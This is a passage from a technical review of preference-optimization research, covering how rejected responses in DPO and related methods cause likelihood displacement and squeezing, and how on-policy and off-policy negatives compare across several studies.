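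For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score by summing the hidden states across each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the chosen response's sum. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement in two common preference datasets, and other measures of similarity didn't identify them. In safety training, where the chosen responses are often refusals, displacement can make a model refuse less.

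Pairs of similar responses are still the main suspected cause of displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists three studies that attribute it to such pairs, each using a different measure of similarity. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. These drops can't be seen in a total over the whole response.

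Examples in a batch also affect one another. When Kim and colleagues took one step on a single pair, the chosen response and a response similar in meaning to it became more likely, while the rejected response became less likely. One step on a whole batch made many of the chosen responses less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning across the batch. Razin and colleagues saw displacement with only one prompt, but over many steps, so the two results are compatible.

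Squeezing depends on how likely the rejected response is, and displacement depends on how similar it is to the chosen one. A sample from the current model is fairly likely, which limits squeezing. But if the chosen response also comes from the current model, the two will tend to be similar, which encourages displacement. An unrelated model's answer is easier to tell apart from the chosen one but more likely to cause squeezing. Comparisons of on-policy and off-policy negatives therefore vary both likelihood and similarity, unless the experimenter controls for one of them.

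### What the rejected side does over a whole run

A single step's effect on where probability goes may not persist over a training run, because the model changes and the chosen responses also shift probability. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops *endpoint probing* to separate the effects of the chosen and rejected responses across training.

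A model is first trained to the end and then used to answer a set of held-out prompts. These answers are the *endpoints*. At each checkpoint saved during the run, the score is the inner product of the gradient of the loss on the endpoints and the gradient of the training loss. If the score is positive, the next training step will bring the model closer to the endpoints. Because gradients add, the chosen and rejected terms of the DPO loss can be scored separately. The scores matched the actual effect of one step almost perfectly (R² close to 1).

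As a check, the team tested negative preference optimization, a method that trains only on rejected responses and that developers use to make models forget things. Its scores were positive throughout, so pushing responses down can by itself lead a model steadily towards particular answers, as the squeezing account predicts.

DPO behaved differently. The team trained Pythia-2.8B on the off-policy pairs of UltraFeedback. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the chosen side accounted for most of the model's movement to its endpoints, and the rejected side had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset of requests for help, the chosen side at first pushed the model towards the endpoints while the rejected side pushed against them. Later in training the roles reversed, and the rejected side pushed the model towards the endpoints. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar switch.

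If the pattern holds more widely, the choice of negatives would matter most on prompts unlike the training data, where developers are least likely to look. The second dataset still consisted of ordinary requests for help, so the experiment doesn't show what happens on very different prompts. The endpoints are only where the model ended up, which may or may not be good.

To test whether the brake was useful, the team removed the rejected term early in training in one run and the chosen term late in training in another. Both changes lowered win rates. Yet their proposed improvement to DPO also weakens the brake early on, by gradually shifting weight from the chosen term to the rejected term, and it beat standard DPO on AlpacaEval for all the models they tried. The gradual shift and the extra weight the schedule gives to whichever term it favours may explain the difference, but the experiments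 don't isolate either.

The study also covers two methods that learn from fresh samples. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current model, scores them with a reward model, and raises or lowers each token's probability according to whether it turned out better or worse than expected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works similarly but compares each response with others to the same prompt. In both methods, pushing up good samples consistently moved the model towards its endpoints, while pushing down bad ones consistently moved it away. For PPO, the two effects nearly cancelled. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the negatives keep the model exploring alternatives, though they acknowledge that they can't tell from the scores whether it found better ones.

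*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite about reinforcement learning, that negative feedback speeds up a collapse onto a few dominant reasoning paths. In the four-response example, pushing down A spreads probability out, while pushing down D concentrates it. Which effect dominates in a real run will depend on how probable the penalized tokens are. The contrast between DPO and PPO can't settle whether on-policy sampling is responsible, because the two also differ in their loss, reward signal and how often they refresh the data.

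### Using the same negatives again and again

A fixed dataset repeats the same rejected responses every epoch, even as the model changes. In the four-response example, three consecutive pushes on D raise A from 70% to 95% and lower B from 20% to 4%. D drops from 1% to about 0.006%, but the pushes don't weaken, because each one lowers D's logit by 1 minus D's probability.

Repeatedly rejecting A eventually has much the same effect, although the first updates differ. After three updates, A's probability has fallen to 0.24 and B is now the most likely response at 0.59. The fourth update raises B to 0.78, and C's probability begins to fall. A likely negative therefore becomes an unlikely one if training keeps reusing it. In DPO, the shrinking weight on each pair slows this process.

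Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, analyse reuse when every sample keeps a fixed positive or negative weight. Let ρ be the total negative weight divided by the total positive weight. For a softmax policy, let m₊ be the shares of each response among the positive samples and m₋ the shares among the negative ones. If ρ is below 1, the policy comes to rest at

m* = m₊ + [ρ / (1 − ρ)] · (m₊ − m₋)

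as long as this gives every response a positive share. The negatives displace the policy past the positive samples, away from the negative ones, and the displacement is stable. It grows as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 1 the policy drifts without stopping, unless the positive and negative samples are identical on average. Above 1, any point of balance is unstable, and the policy moves away from it if disturbed.

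In the earlier example, concise, verbose and wrong answers have shares of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 among the chosen responses and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 among the rejected ones. With ρ = 0.25, the policy settles at about 0.27, 0.70 and 0.03. At ρ = 1/3, the share of wrong answers reaches zero. Above that, the formula gives a negative share, so the policy has no resting point even when the positive samples still outweigh the negative ones.

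DPO gives both sides of a pair the same weight (ρ = 1). With fixed weights it would drift indefinitely, but its weights shrink, which slows the drift. In a simplified version of the model, Huo and colleagues find that at ρ = 1 any pull towards a reference policy, however weak, restores a stable end point.

In small simulated tasks, raising ρ from zero first improved the reward above what positive samples alone achieved, then lowered it and eventually caused collapse. In one task with continuous actions, removing the negatives close to the current policy left the collapse largely unchanged, while removing or capping the remote ones prevented it. Continuous policies are a harsher case than language models because the push from a remote negative grows without limit as the policy moves away, whereas it levels off in a language model's softmax.

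Huo and colleagues' fix keeps a negative example at full weight while it is reasonably probable under the current model, then reduces that weight exponentially as the example's log-probability falls below a threshold. They tested it on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression reaching a target number, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a fixed set of right and wrong answers. With this method, the model solved 15.7% of puzzles within eight attempts, compared with 14.0% when it learned only from right answers. DPO reached 8.5%, and only 66% of its answers were valid expressions, compared with 99% for the new method. The DPO run started from a separate SFT checkpoint, so the starting points differed, but its performance declined from that checkpoint during training.

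### Gates and bounds on the rejected term

Several variants of DPO weaken the rejected side in a similar way. *Gate-DPO*, from Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio in the loss by a gate between 0 and 1:

g = σ( α · (s − τ) )

In one version, s is the geometric mean token probability of the rejected response under the current model, with τ = 0.10 and α = 50. A rejected response keeps more than 99% of its term when s is 0.20, but less than 2% when s is 0.02. The gate also slows the growth of the margin, so the chosen response receives a strong upward push for longer.

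Mouiche and Bahi compared this with other methods on Pythia-410M and a public dataset of human preferences. IPO trains toward a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO ties each response's log-ratio to a target value. All figures in the table are changes in log-probability.

| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
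| DPO after SFT on both responses | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Some of Gate-DPO's improvement over DPO comes from opening a smaller gap between chosen and rejected responses. IPO is the fairer comparison, since it reached the same gap as Gate-DPO, but it still lowered the probability of the chosen responses and reduced that of unrelated text much more than Gate-DPO did. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, in the second row, did not improve the probability of the chosen responses here, although it had improved win rates in their own tests.

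Squeezing was much more severe in some models than in others. Under plain DPO on the same data, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.9 nats in Pythia-410M, 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B and only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. With the gate, it rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset. There is weaker evidence that people would notice the difference. With GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 as judges, gated models won between 52% and 69% of comparisons with their ungated counterparts, but these comparisons used only 30 prompts.

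*Bounded-DPO*, by Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, instead replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response in the loss with a mixture:

π_mix = λ · π + (1 − λ) · π_ref

At their preferred setting, λ = 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half of the reference's probability. Driving the rejected response's probability to zero therefore widens the gap by at most 0.69 nats, and any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the chosen response's probability. For a dataset with one pair, they prove that the chosen response keeps at least half of its reference probability as long as the loss never rises.

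The two methods treat off-policy negatives differently. Gate-DPO reduces the push on a rejected response based on how unlikely the response is now, so it can weaken the push on another model's answer from the first step. Bounded-DPO's reduction depends on how far the response's probability has fallen from its value under the reference. Its mixture halves the usual push on every rejected response at the start, regardless of who wrote it, and cuts the push to about 9% of usual once the response is ten times less probable than under the reference.

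On IFEval, a test of following instructions, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.2 after training with Bounded-DPO, compared with 25.3 after DPO. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.3, compared with 72.7. On grade-school mathematics, the smaller model scored 30.0% with Bounded-DPO and 27.5% with DPO. Each figure comes from a single run. Cho and colleagues also examined the common alternative of adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses. At typical settings, that term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, which makes much of the training imitation.

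Other repairs include *ACPO* (2026), which scales down only the rejected term when training models that handle images and text, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), which changes the divergence from which the loss is derived. It is still unclear how much to down-weight rejected responses that have low probability under the reference model, because in some experiments these responses produce better models.

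## Experiments that change only the rejected response

Four studies include tests that change the rejected responses and keep the chosen ones fixed. Their results differ on whether a model learns more from its own mistakes or from another model's.

### The default: a student's own mistakes

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds DPO to distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher's answers. The student first answers every training prompt once, then imitates the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, for up to three epochs. One epoch of DPO follows, with the teacher's answers as chosen and the student's initial answers as rejected. The rejected answers are old-policy negatives because imitation has changed the student by the time DPO starts.

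Chen and colleagues argue that the rejected responses should come from the student because DPO then lowers the probability of answers the student would give. Training against another model's bad answer may correct a mistake the student never makes.

They tested this on two 3-billion-parameter students by replacing only the rejected responses. GPT-4o rated each student's answers alongside its own, and a score of 50 meant the two were equally good.

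| Rejected responses | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own, from before imitation | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| Student's own, resampled at step 100 of DPO | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Student's own, resampled at step 200 of DPO | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| The other 3B model's | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deliberately poor GPT-4o-mini answers | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| None (imitation only, from an earlier study) | 47.5 | 47.6 |

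Both students did best with their own early answers and worse with fresher ones, though the differences are small and rest on 500 test prompts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the labels, since an improving student's answers are no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. The cancellation described earlier could also explain it, because DPO with fresh on-policy negatives approximates imitation. The scores after resampling at step 200 are close to those for imitation alone.

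### Smaller models' mistakes

Cai and colleagues followed this recipe in the coding experiments described earlier, where they changed only the source of the rejected answers and ran the code to confirm that each one was wrong. Their students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They first trained each student to imitate GPT-4o's answers to about 76,000 problems, then ran DPO on 24,248 new problems with β = 0.1 for up to one epoch, or about 95 updates.

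The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each student answered 5,000 held-out problems four times. "Original" means the student before it imitated GPT-4o, and "current" means the student at the start of DPO.

| Student | Before DPO | More imitation instead of DPO | DPO, smaller models' mistakes | DPO, original model's mistakes | DPO, current model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
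| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 57.4–58.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 61.6–62.6 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 64.7–65.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 66.7–67.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 |

The smaller models were other Qwen2.5 models, used as released. In all 18 combinations of student and smaller model, rejected answers from the smaller model worked better than either kind of the student's own mistakes. The same was true of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in all nine combinations with the three larger students. By a rough measure based on parameters and tokens, generating the rejected answers for the 72B student with a 0.5B model took less than 1% of the computation needed to generate them with the student itself.

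On-policy negatives did worst for every student, and they left the 7B and 14B students clearly less accurate than before DPO. Old-policy negatives, which came from the original model, did better at all four sizes. This agrees with the resampling result in *SODA*. Mislabelled pairs can't explain the difference here, because every rejected answer was wrong.

Other tests gave less uniform results. On a weighted average of four external coding benchmarks, 16 of the 18 combinations beat both kinds of the student's own mistakes. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, 11 of 14 did so on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The three exceptions were all at 72B, where using the student's own mistakes gave 91.8% and using those of three of the smaller models gave between 91.5% and 91.7%.

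All the students came from one model family, the tasks had checkable answers, and training lasted one round. The main outcome was accuracy. The experiments didn't measure KL from the starting model or changes in refusals, so they provide little evidence about drift in behaviour that unit tests don't cover.

### Sampled answers and most likely answers

The advantage of smaller models' mistakes shrinks when the student answers by *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at every step. These are the results for the 14B student:

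| Rejected responses | Greedy answer correct | Sampled answers correct | At least one of four samples correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model's mistakes | 64.3 | 62.6 | 74.0 |
| Original 14B model's mistakes | 62.0 | 59.6 | 72.3 |
| Current 14B model's mistakes | 63.3 | 58.2 | 73.7 |

Using the 3B model's mistakes as rejected responses, instead of the current model's, raised sampled accuracy by 4.4 points but greedy accuracy by only 1.0. The two students solved nearly the same share of problems in four attempts, but the one trained against its own current mistakes was less consistent across attempts. At 72B, smaller models' mistakes no longer gave higher greedy accuracy than the original model's. Accuracy was 68.1–68.6% with the smaller models' mistakes and 68.3% with the original model's.

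This pattern fits the earlier four-response example, in which pushing down a likely response spread probability over the alternatives. A student trained against its own likely answers may give more varied answers, and so make more mistakes when sampled. Cai and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't explain the whole difference, since training against the 3B model's mistakes also improved greedy accuracy.

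### Mixing, moving and shuffling the rejected responses

Cai and colleagues also analysed rejected responses in their simplified model of DPO. They score a source of rejected responses by how far it moves training along the direction that most improves accuracy (a), and by the share of that movement that goes the wrong way (c). Its net benefit, measured against a comparison source, is a · (1 − 2c). A source with a = 1 and c = 0.3 has a net benefit of 0.4, the same as one with a = 0.5 and c = 0.1. These quantities can't be observed directly, so they tested some of the model's consequences.

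When rejected responses come from two sources, the predicted benefit is the weighted average of the benefits from each source. For the 14B student, the team randomly assigned each problem a wrong answer from either the original 14B model or a 1B Llama model. As the Llama share rose from 0 to 25, 50, 75 and 100%, accuracy rose from 59.73% to 61.58%, 62.04%, 62.67% and 63.28%. About half of the gain came from replacing the first quarter of the responses. Accuracy followed a similar pattern when Qwen2.5-3B took the place of the Llama model, rising from 59.58% to 62.63%. Both series start from the same recipe, so the 0.15-point difference between their starting scores roughly indicates the noise.

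Another set of experiments damaged the smaller models' answers step by step. *Moved* answers were wrong answers to other problems, with the main function renamed to match the new problem. *Shuffled* answers were moved answers with their code tokens in random order, so they were no longer valid programs. *Gibberish* was artificial text of the same length.

| Student | More imitation | Gibberish | Shuffled | Moved | Intact |
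|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Using gibberish as the rejected response added almost nothing over imitation alone, except for the 7B student, even though DPO lowered the probability of gibberish more than that of any of the real code. Gibberish still worked better than the student's own mistakes for the 7B, 14B and 32B students. The 14B student reached 60.9% with gibberish and 59.6% or 58.2% with its own failed programs.

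Rejected answers moved to other problems can't teach the student which mistake to avoid on a particular problem, yet they kept roughly half or more of the advantage over gibberish. Even shuffled code helped a little. This may be because the pairs still discourage tokens that are more common in a small model's code than in GPT-4o's. That would change the student's coding habits in general, which is closer to drift than to correcting specific errors.

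### How much reference likelihood explains

The reference model usually assigned lower probability to the smaller models' mistakes than to the student's own. For each student, accuracy tended to be higher when the source's mistakes were less likely under the reference model, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97. Each correlation is based on only five to eight sources, which also differ in size and in the kinds of errors they make.

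To separate the effect of likelihood from that of the source model, Cai and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem from each of five models. They built three datasets per model, one favouring answers with low reference likelihood, one favouring high likelihood and one choosing at random. They kept a problem only if the three selected answers passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. For every source, the 14B student scored higher when trained on the low-likelihood dataset than on the high-likelihood one. The difference was largest when the source was a 1.5B model (63.14% against 61.88%) and was between 0.45 and 0.63 points for the other four.

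Reference likelihood therefore has an effect of its own, but the same data suggest that it is a small part of the advantage of smaller models:

| Rejected responses for the 14B student | Average log-probability per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model's, random choice | −0.263 | 59.4 |
| Original 14B model's, favouring low likelihood | −0.363 | 59.9 |
| 3B model's, random choice | −0.363 | 62.9 |

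Making the 14B model's mistakes as unlikely as the 3B model's closed only about 0.5 points of a 3.4-point gap. The rest must come from something else about the answers, perhaps the errors themselves. Cai and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one on the main point. A program that returns the largest number but never anything below zero is a near miss, and rejecting it corrects only the mistaken lower limit. If a student's own failures are more often near misses, the student would learn less from them. The experiments don't directly compare near misses with cruder errors.

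Several measures of the training process did not explain the ranking of sources. At the first update for the 14B student, the average push from the current model's mistakes was the weakest, at 1.6, compared with 2.1–3.1 for mistakes from smaller models. That fits the cancellation expected of on-policy samples. But the original model's mistakes produced a push of 2.3, within the range for smaller models, and still led to lower accuracy than the smaller models' mistakes did.

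The closest measure of drift is the change in log-probability on 512 fixed prompts. Training against the current model's mistakes lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 6.8 nats and that of the rejected responses by 16.3. Training against the 3B model's mistakes lowered them by 10.2 and 63.5. This second run had greater likelihood displacement but produced the more accurate model. Across sources, the change in the chosen responses' probability had almost no correlation with the gain in accuracy. In every run, the student gained some abilities and lost others, and after DPO it failed between 215 and 324 of the held-out problems it had solved before.

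### Changing the quality of rejected responses

Pan and colleagues found that the rejected responses mattered much less than the chosen ones. They started from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model, collected five answers to each prompt from several sources, and used a reward model to rank them from worst to best. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7.

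| Response that varies | Worst | Low | Medium | High | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, with the best answer chosen | 36.5 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 33.6 | – |
| Chosen, with the worst answer rejected | – | 25.8 | 26.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 |

Changing the rejected answer moved the win rate by 2.9 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by 10.7, even though the average reward of the rejected answers varied more (from −8.5 to −3.2) than that of the chosen answers (from −4.9 to −0.9). With a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant 2, the win rate moved by 1.7 points when the rejected answer changed and 5.7 when the chosen one did.

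Two further comparisons kept the chosen answers the same but made the rejected ones worse. Win rates rose from 31.6 to 33.0 in one and from 28.4 to 29.2 in the other. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the quality gap roughly constant raised win rates by 7.1 and 8.7 points.

The choice of rejected answers still had some effect. On UltraFeedback, rejecting the worst answers gave the highest score on four of the five benchmarks. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, was 62.2, compared with 58.6–59.4 for the other choices. This pattern did not appear on Open Assistant 2.

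Pan and colleagues' test of their theorem on fresh on-policy negatives, with the best answers as chosen, gave scores close to those of imitation. Comparing them with the run that rejected the worst of the collected answers reveals a difference that the theorem doesn't address:

| Training on the best UltraFeedback answers | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
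| Imitation only | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, current model's answers rejected | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, worst collected answers rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

On-policy negatives gave a win rate in chat about one point higher, but lower scores on general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and TruthfulQA. The two models therefore changed in different ways despite performing similarly in chat. This is some of the best evidence among these experiments that rejected responses affect the direction of drift, although the comparison wasn't designed to test that.

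In another experiment, replacing 10% of the data with pairs containing an on-policy answer raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5 to 39.4. The model's answer becomes the chosen response whenever it outscores the original, so the gain may come from changes to either the chosen or the rejected responses.

### An earlier four-way comparison in mathematics

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, tested all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy chosen and rejected responses. They trained 13B and 33B Baichuan2 models on MATH problems. For the on-policy responses, the 33B model wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's solutions, and a 7B Qwen model wrote the off-policy rejected ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave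 full marks on MATH and SuperCLUE-Math, a test the models hadn't trained on.

| Chosen | Rejected | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Baichuan | Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset | Baichuan | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

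With the chosen source held fixed, Baichuan's rejected answers beat Qwen's in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was large, at 72.2% against 80.2%.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Yan and colleagues reused the 33B model's answers to train the 13B model, so the 13B model's "on-policy" negatives came from a larger model in the same family. Second, GPT-4 selected the worst of eight Baichuan answers, but the paper describes no such selection for Qwen's answers, some of which may have been correct. Label quality may therefore differ along with the source.

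According to Yan and colleagues, fully on-policy pairs succeed because the probability of the rejected responses falls slowly. In the 33B model, that probability fell by only 0.004 nats per token when both responses came from Baichuan, and by 0.31 when the rejected ones came from Qwen. The 13B results fit this explanation less well. The probability fell fastest, also by 0.31, when the chosen responses were dataset solutions and the rejected ones were Baichuan's answers, yet this run still beat both runs that used Qwen's answers.

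### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between Pan and colleagues and Cai and colleagues probably comes from how much the model still had to learn from the chosen responses. Pan's starting model had not trained on those responses, and imitating the best of them raised its win rate from 12.7 to 35.8. Cai's students had already imitated GPT-4o on 76,000 problems, and more imitation changed their accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.6 points. The rejected responses had broadly similar effects in both studies, about 3 points in Pan's main comparison and between 2 and 6 in Cai's, depending on the student. Those effects look minor in Pan's study because imitation added 23 points there, and important in Cai's because imitation changed so little. This comparison is rough because the scores measure different things. A direct test would repeat Cai's experiment without the imitation stage.

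The studies also varied different properties of the rejected answers. Pan and colleagues sorted answers by reward score, and each quality level could contain answers from several models. They didn't report how likely each answer was under the reference model, so the worse answers weren't necessarily less probable. Cai and colleagues varied the source of the rejected answers and required all of them to be wrong.

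The students in *SODA* were also trained on the teacher's answers first, so that step can't explain why their own mistakes worked better as rejected responses. But *SODA* compared those mistakes only with responses from a model of about the same size and deliberately damaged text from a larger model, not with a smaller model's answers. It also used chat prompts and didn't check that the teacher's answer was better. The delta learning results suggest that a smaller model's answers might work well there too, but those experiments also changed the chosen responses.

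The type of task doesn't fully explain the differences in results either. On-policy or old-policy negatives did well in chat and badly in code, but the two studies of mathematics had opposite results. Those studies used different models, teachers and labelling, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible.

### Unlikely rejected responses and squeezing

Gradient theory warns that pushing down unlikely responses causes squeezing, yet Cai and colleagues got better models from less likely ones. Part of the answer is that their "unlikely" responses were still quite probable. The table converts average log-probabilities per token into typical token probabilities:

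| Rejected responses | Model in training | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's mistakes | Qwen2.5-14B | 92% |
| Original model's mistakes | Qwen2.5-14B | 80% |
| 0.5B model's mistakes | Qwen2.5-14B | 68% |
| 0.5B model's, favouring low likelihood | Qwen2.5-14B | 50% |
| Baichuan2-33B's answers | Baichuan2-33B | 70% |
| Qwen-7B's answers | Baichuan2-33B | 32–33% |
| Qwen-7B's answers | Baichuan2-13B | 18% |

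Gate-DPO weakens the push on unlikely rejected responses, but its threshold is 10%, so it would leave nearly all of the push on the 0.5B model's mistakes. The Qwen answers that did badly in most of Yan and colleagues' comparisons were much less likely under the model in training. The benefit may therefore rise as rejected responses become moderately less likely, then disappear as they become very unlikely or stop resembling the task. This pattern comes from comparing different models and tasks, and no experiment has followed one model through the whole range. Averages can also hide a few very improbable tokens, where squeezing would be strongest.

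Yan and colleagues argue that harm arises because the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. But training changes probabilities indirectly, by adjusting weights that change logits, and their appendix finds that token-level gradients for the chosen and rejected responses have the same scale. They still expect problems to build up over a whole response.

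Squeezing can also be useful. It moves probability towards what the model already prefers, and the 14B student's greedy answer was correct on 62% of problems before DPO. Concentrating probability on that answer would make the student's samples more reliable, which is consistent with the results for sampled and greedy answers. If the model's preferred response were evasive or flattering, squeezing could strengthen that habit, and a coding test wouldn't detect it.

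The length of training matters too. Even gibberish rejected responses did no visible harm in Cai and colleagues' runs, but those runs lasted only about 95 updates and used each pair once. The severe squeezing that Ren and Sutherland observed built up over several passes through the same data.

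## Experiments that change where both responses come from

Most comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data replace the whole pair. One run trains on two responses from the model itself and another on two responses from other models, so the difference in scores combines the effects of changing the chosen and rejected responses. If both effects have the same sign, the difference is an upper limit on what the rejected responses contributed. If they have opposite signs, they can cancel. In Yan and colleagues' four-way comparison, the 33B model scored the same on SuperCLUE-Math with fully on-policy and fully off-policy pairs, although swapping only the rejected responses moved its score by 5 to 8 points.

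### The 2024 case for on-policy data

Much of the case for on-policy data comes from three 2024 papers. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from the model during training and had a stronger language model judge them. Tajwar and colleagues stated their conclusion in their title, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, Tang and colleagues found that methods that sample during training beat those using a fixed dataset.

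*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) points out some limits of this evidence. Tajwar and colleagues used a controlled setting that differs from real preference training, and the gap that Tang and colleagues found was smallest on general chat. Other studies compared PPO with DPO, which changes the algorithm along with the data. Some found PPO ahead, while others found hardly any difference.

### Two rounds of training in four orders

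Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with two rounds of DPO, using every order of on-policy and off-policy data. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the model wrote two answers to each of the same prompts at the start of the round. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of pairs. Each round used the model's latest state as the reference policy.

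Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through preference training, while Zephyr-7B and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 had only been trained to imitate chat answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with average answer length in brackets.

| Data used | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 24.6 (1,924) | 8.1 (824) | 5.8 (915) |
| Off-policy | 27.7 (1,605) | 20.8 (1,903) | 6.0 (983) |
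| On-policy | 34.0 (2,014) | 13.7 (1,278) | 4.2 (961) |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 (1,723) | 23.8 (1,757) | 6.4 (1,077) |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 (2,094) | 33.3 (2,575) | 4.9 (995) |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 (2,010) | 22.2 (1,656) | 5.7 (991) |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 (2,473) | 19.2 (1,746) | 5.6 (946) |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own answers (on-policy data) as from UltraFeedback (off-policy data), while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback as from its own answers. After one off-policy round, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and only 3.0 from more UltraFeedback pairs. It also scored higher when off-policy data came first (33.3) than when on-policy data did (22.2). Phi-2 hardly improved with either kind of data.

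The changes in length are more informative about the direction of drift. In the first round, Llama-3's answers became shorter with UltraFeedback pairs and longer with pairs it had generated itself, with the same prompts and judge. Every on-policy round lengthened the answers of both Llama-3 and Zephyr. After off-policy rounds, answer lengths were between 1,605 and 2,010, whether they had been 824 or 2,014 before the round. A fixed dataset may pull a model towards a certain length, while with fresh pairs the judge can favour longer answers again each round. Under ideal Bradley–Terry conditions, the source of the answers would eventually stop mattering, but one pass through the data is far too short for that.

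### Stages of training or better answers?

Sun and colleagues explain their results by dividing training into two stages. In the *preference injection stage*, a model has learned little about the judge's preferences and learns most from diverse answers. In the *preference fine-tuning stage*, it already writes fairly good answers and learns most from high-quality ones. On this account, Llama-3 was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after an off-policy round, and Phi-2 never reached it.

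They also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, to separate the effect of these qualities from the effect of who wrote the answers. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but they were of higher quality than UltraFeedback and, by their measure, less diverse. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own pairs did (5.6) and much less than UltraFeedback did (12.7). After an off-policy round, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own and 3.0 for UltraFeedback. Without the length correction, the Llama-3 pairs and Zephyr's own gave nearly the same second-round win rate (37.0 and 36.9). Most of the advantage of on-policy data over UltraFeedback therefore didn't depend on Zephyr having written the answers.

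They also propose a low-compute test for choosing the data. PairRM compares the model's answers with the dataset's on 2,000 prompts, and the developer uses on-policy data if the model's answers win more than half the time. Before training, Llama-3's answers won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. Across these three models plus Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, though some differences were only a few tenths of a point.

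This success suggests a simpler explanation than stages. When a model's own answers are better than the dataset's, on-policy training also improves the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues found that chosen responses matter much more than rejected ones for a model that hasn't yet learned from the chosen ones. The Llama-3 and Zephyr results might therefore reveal little about negatives.

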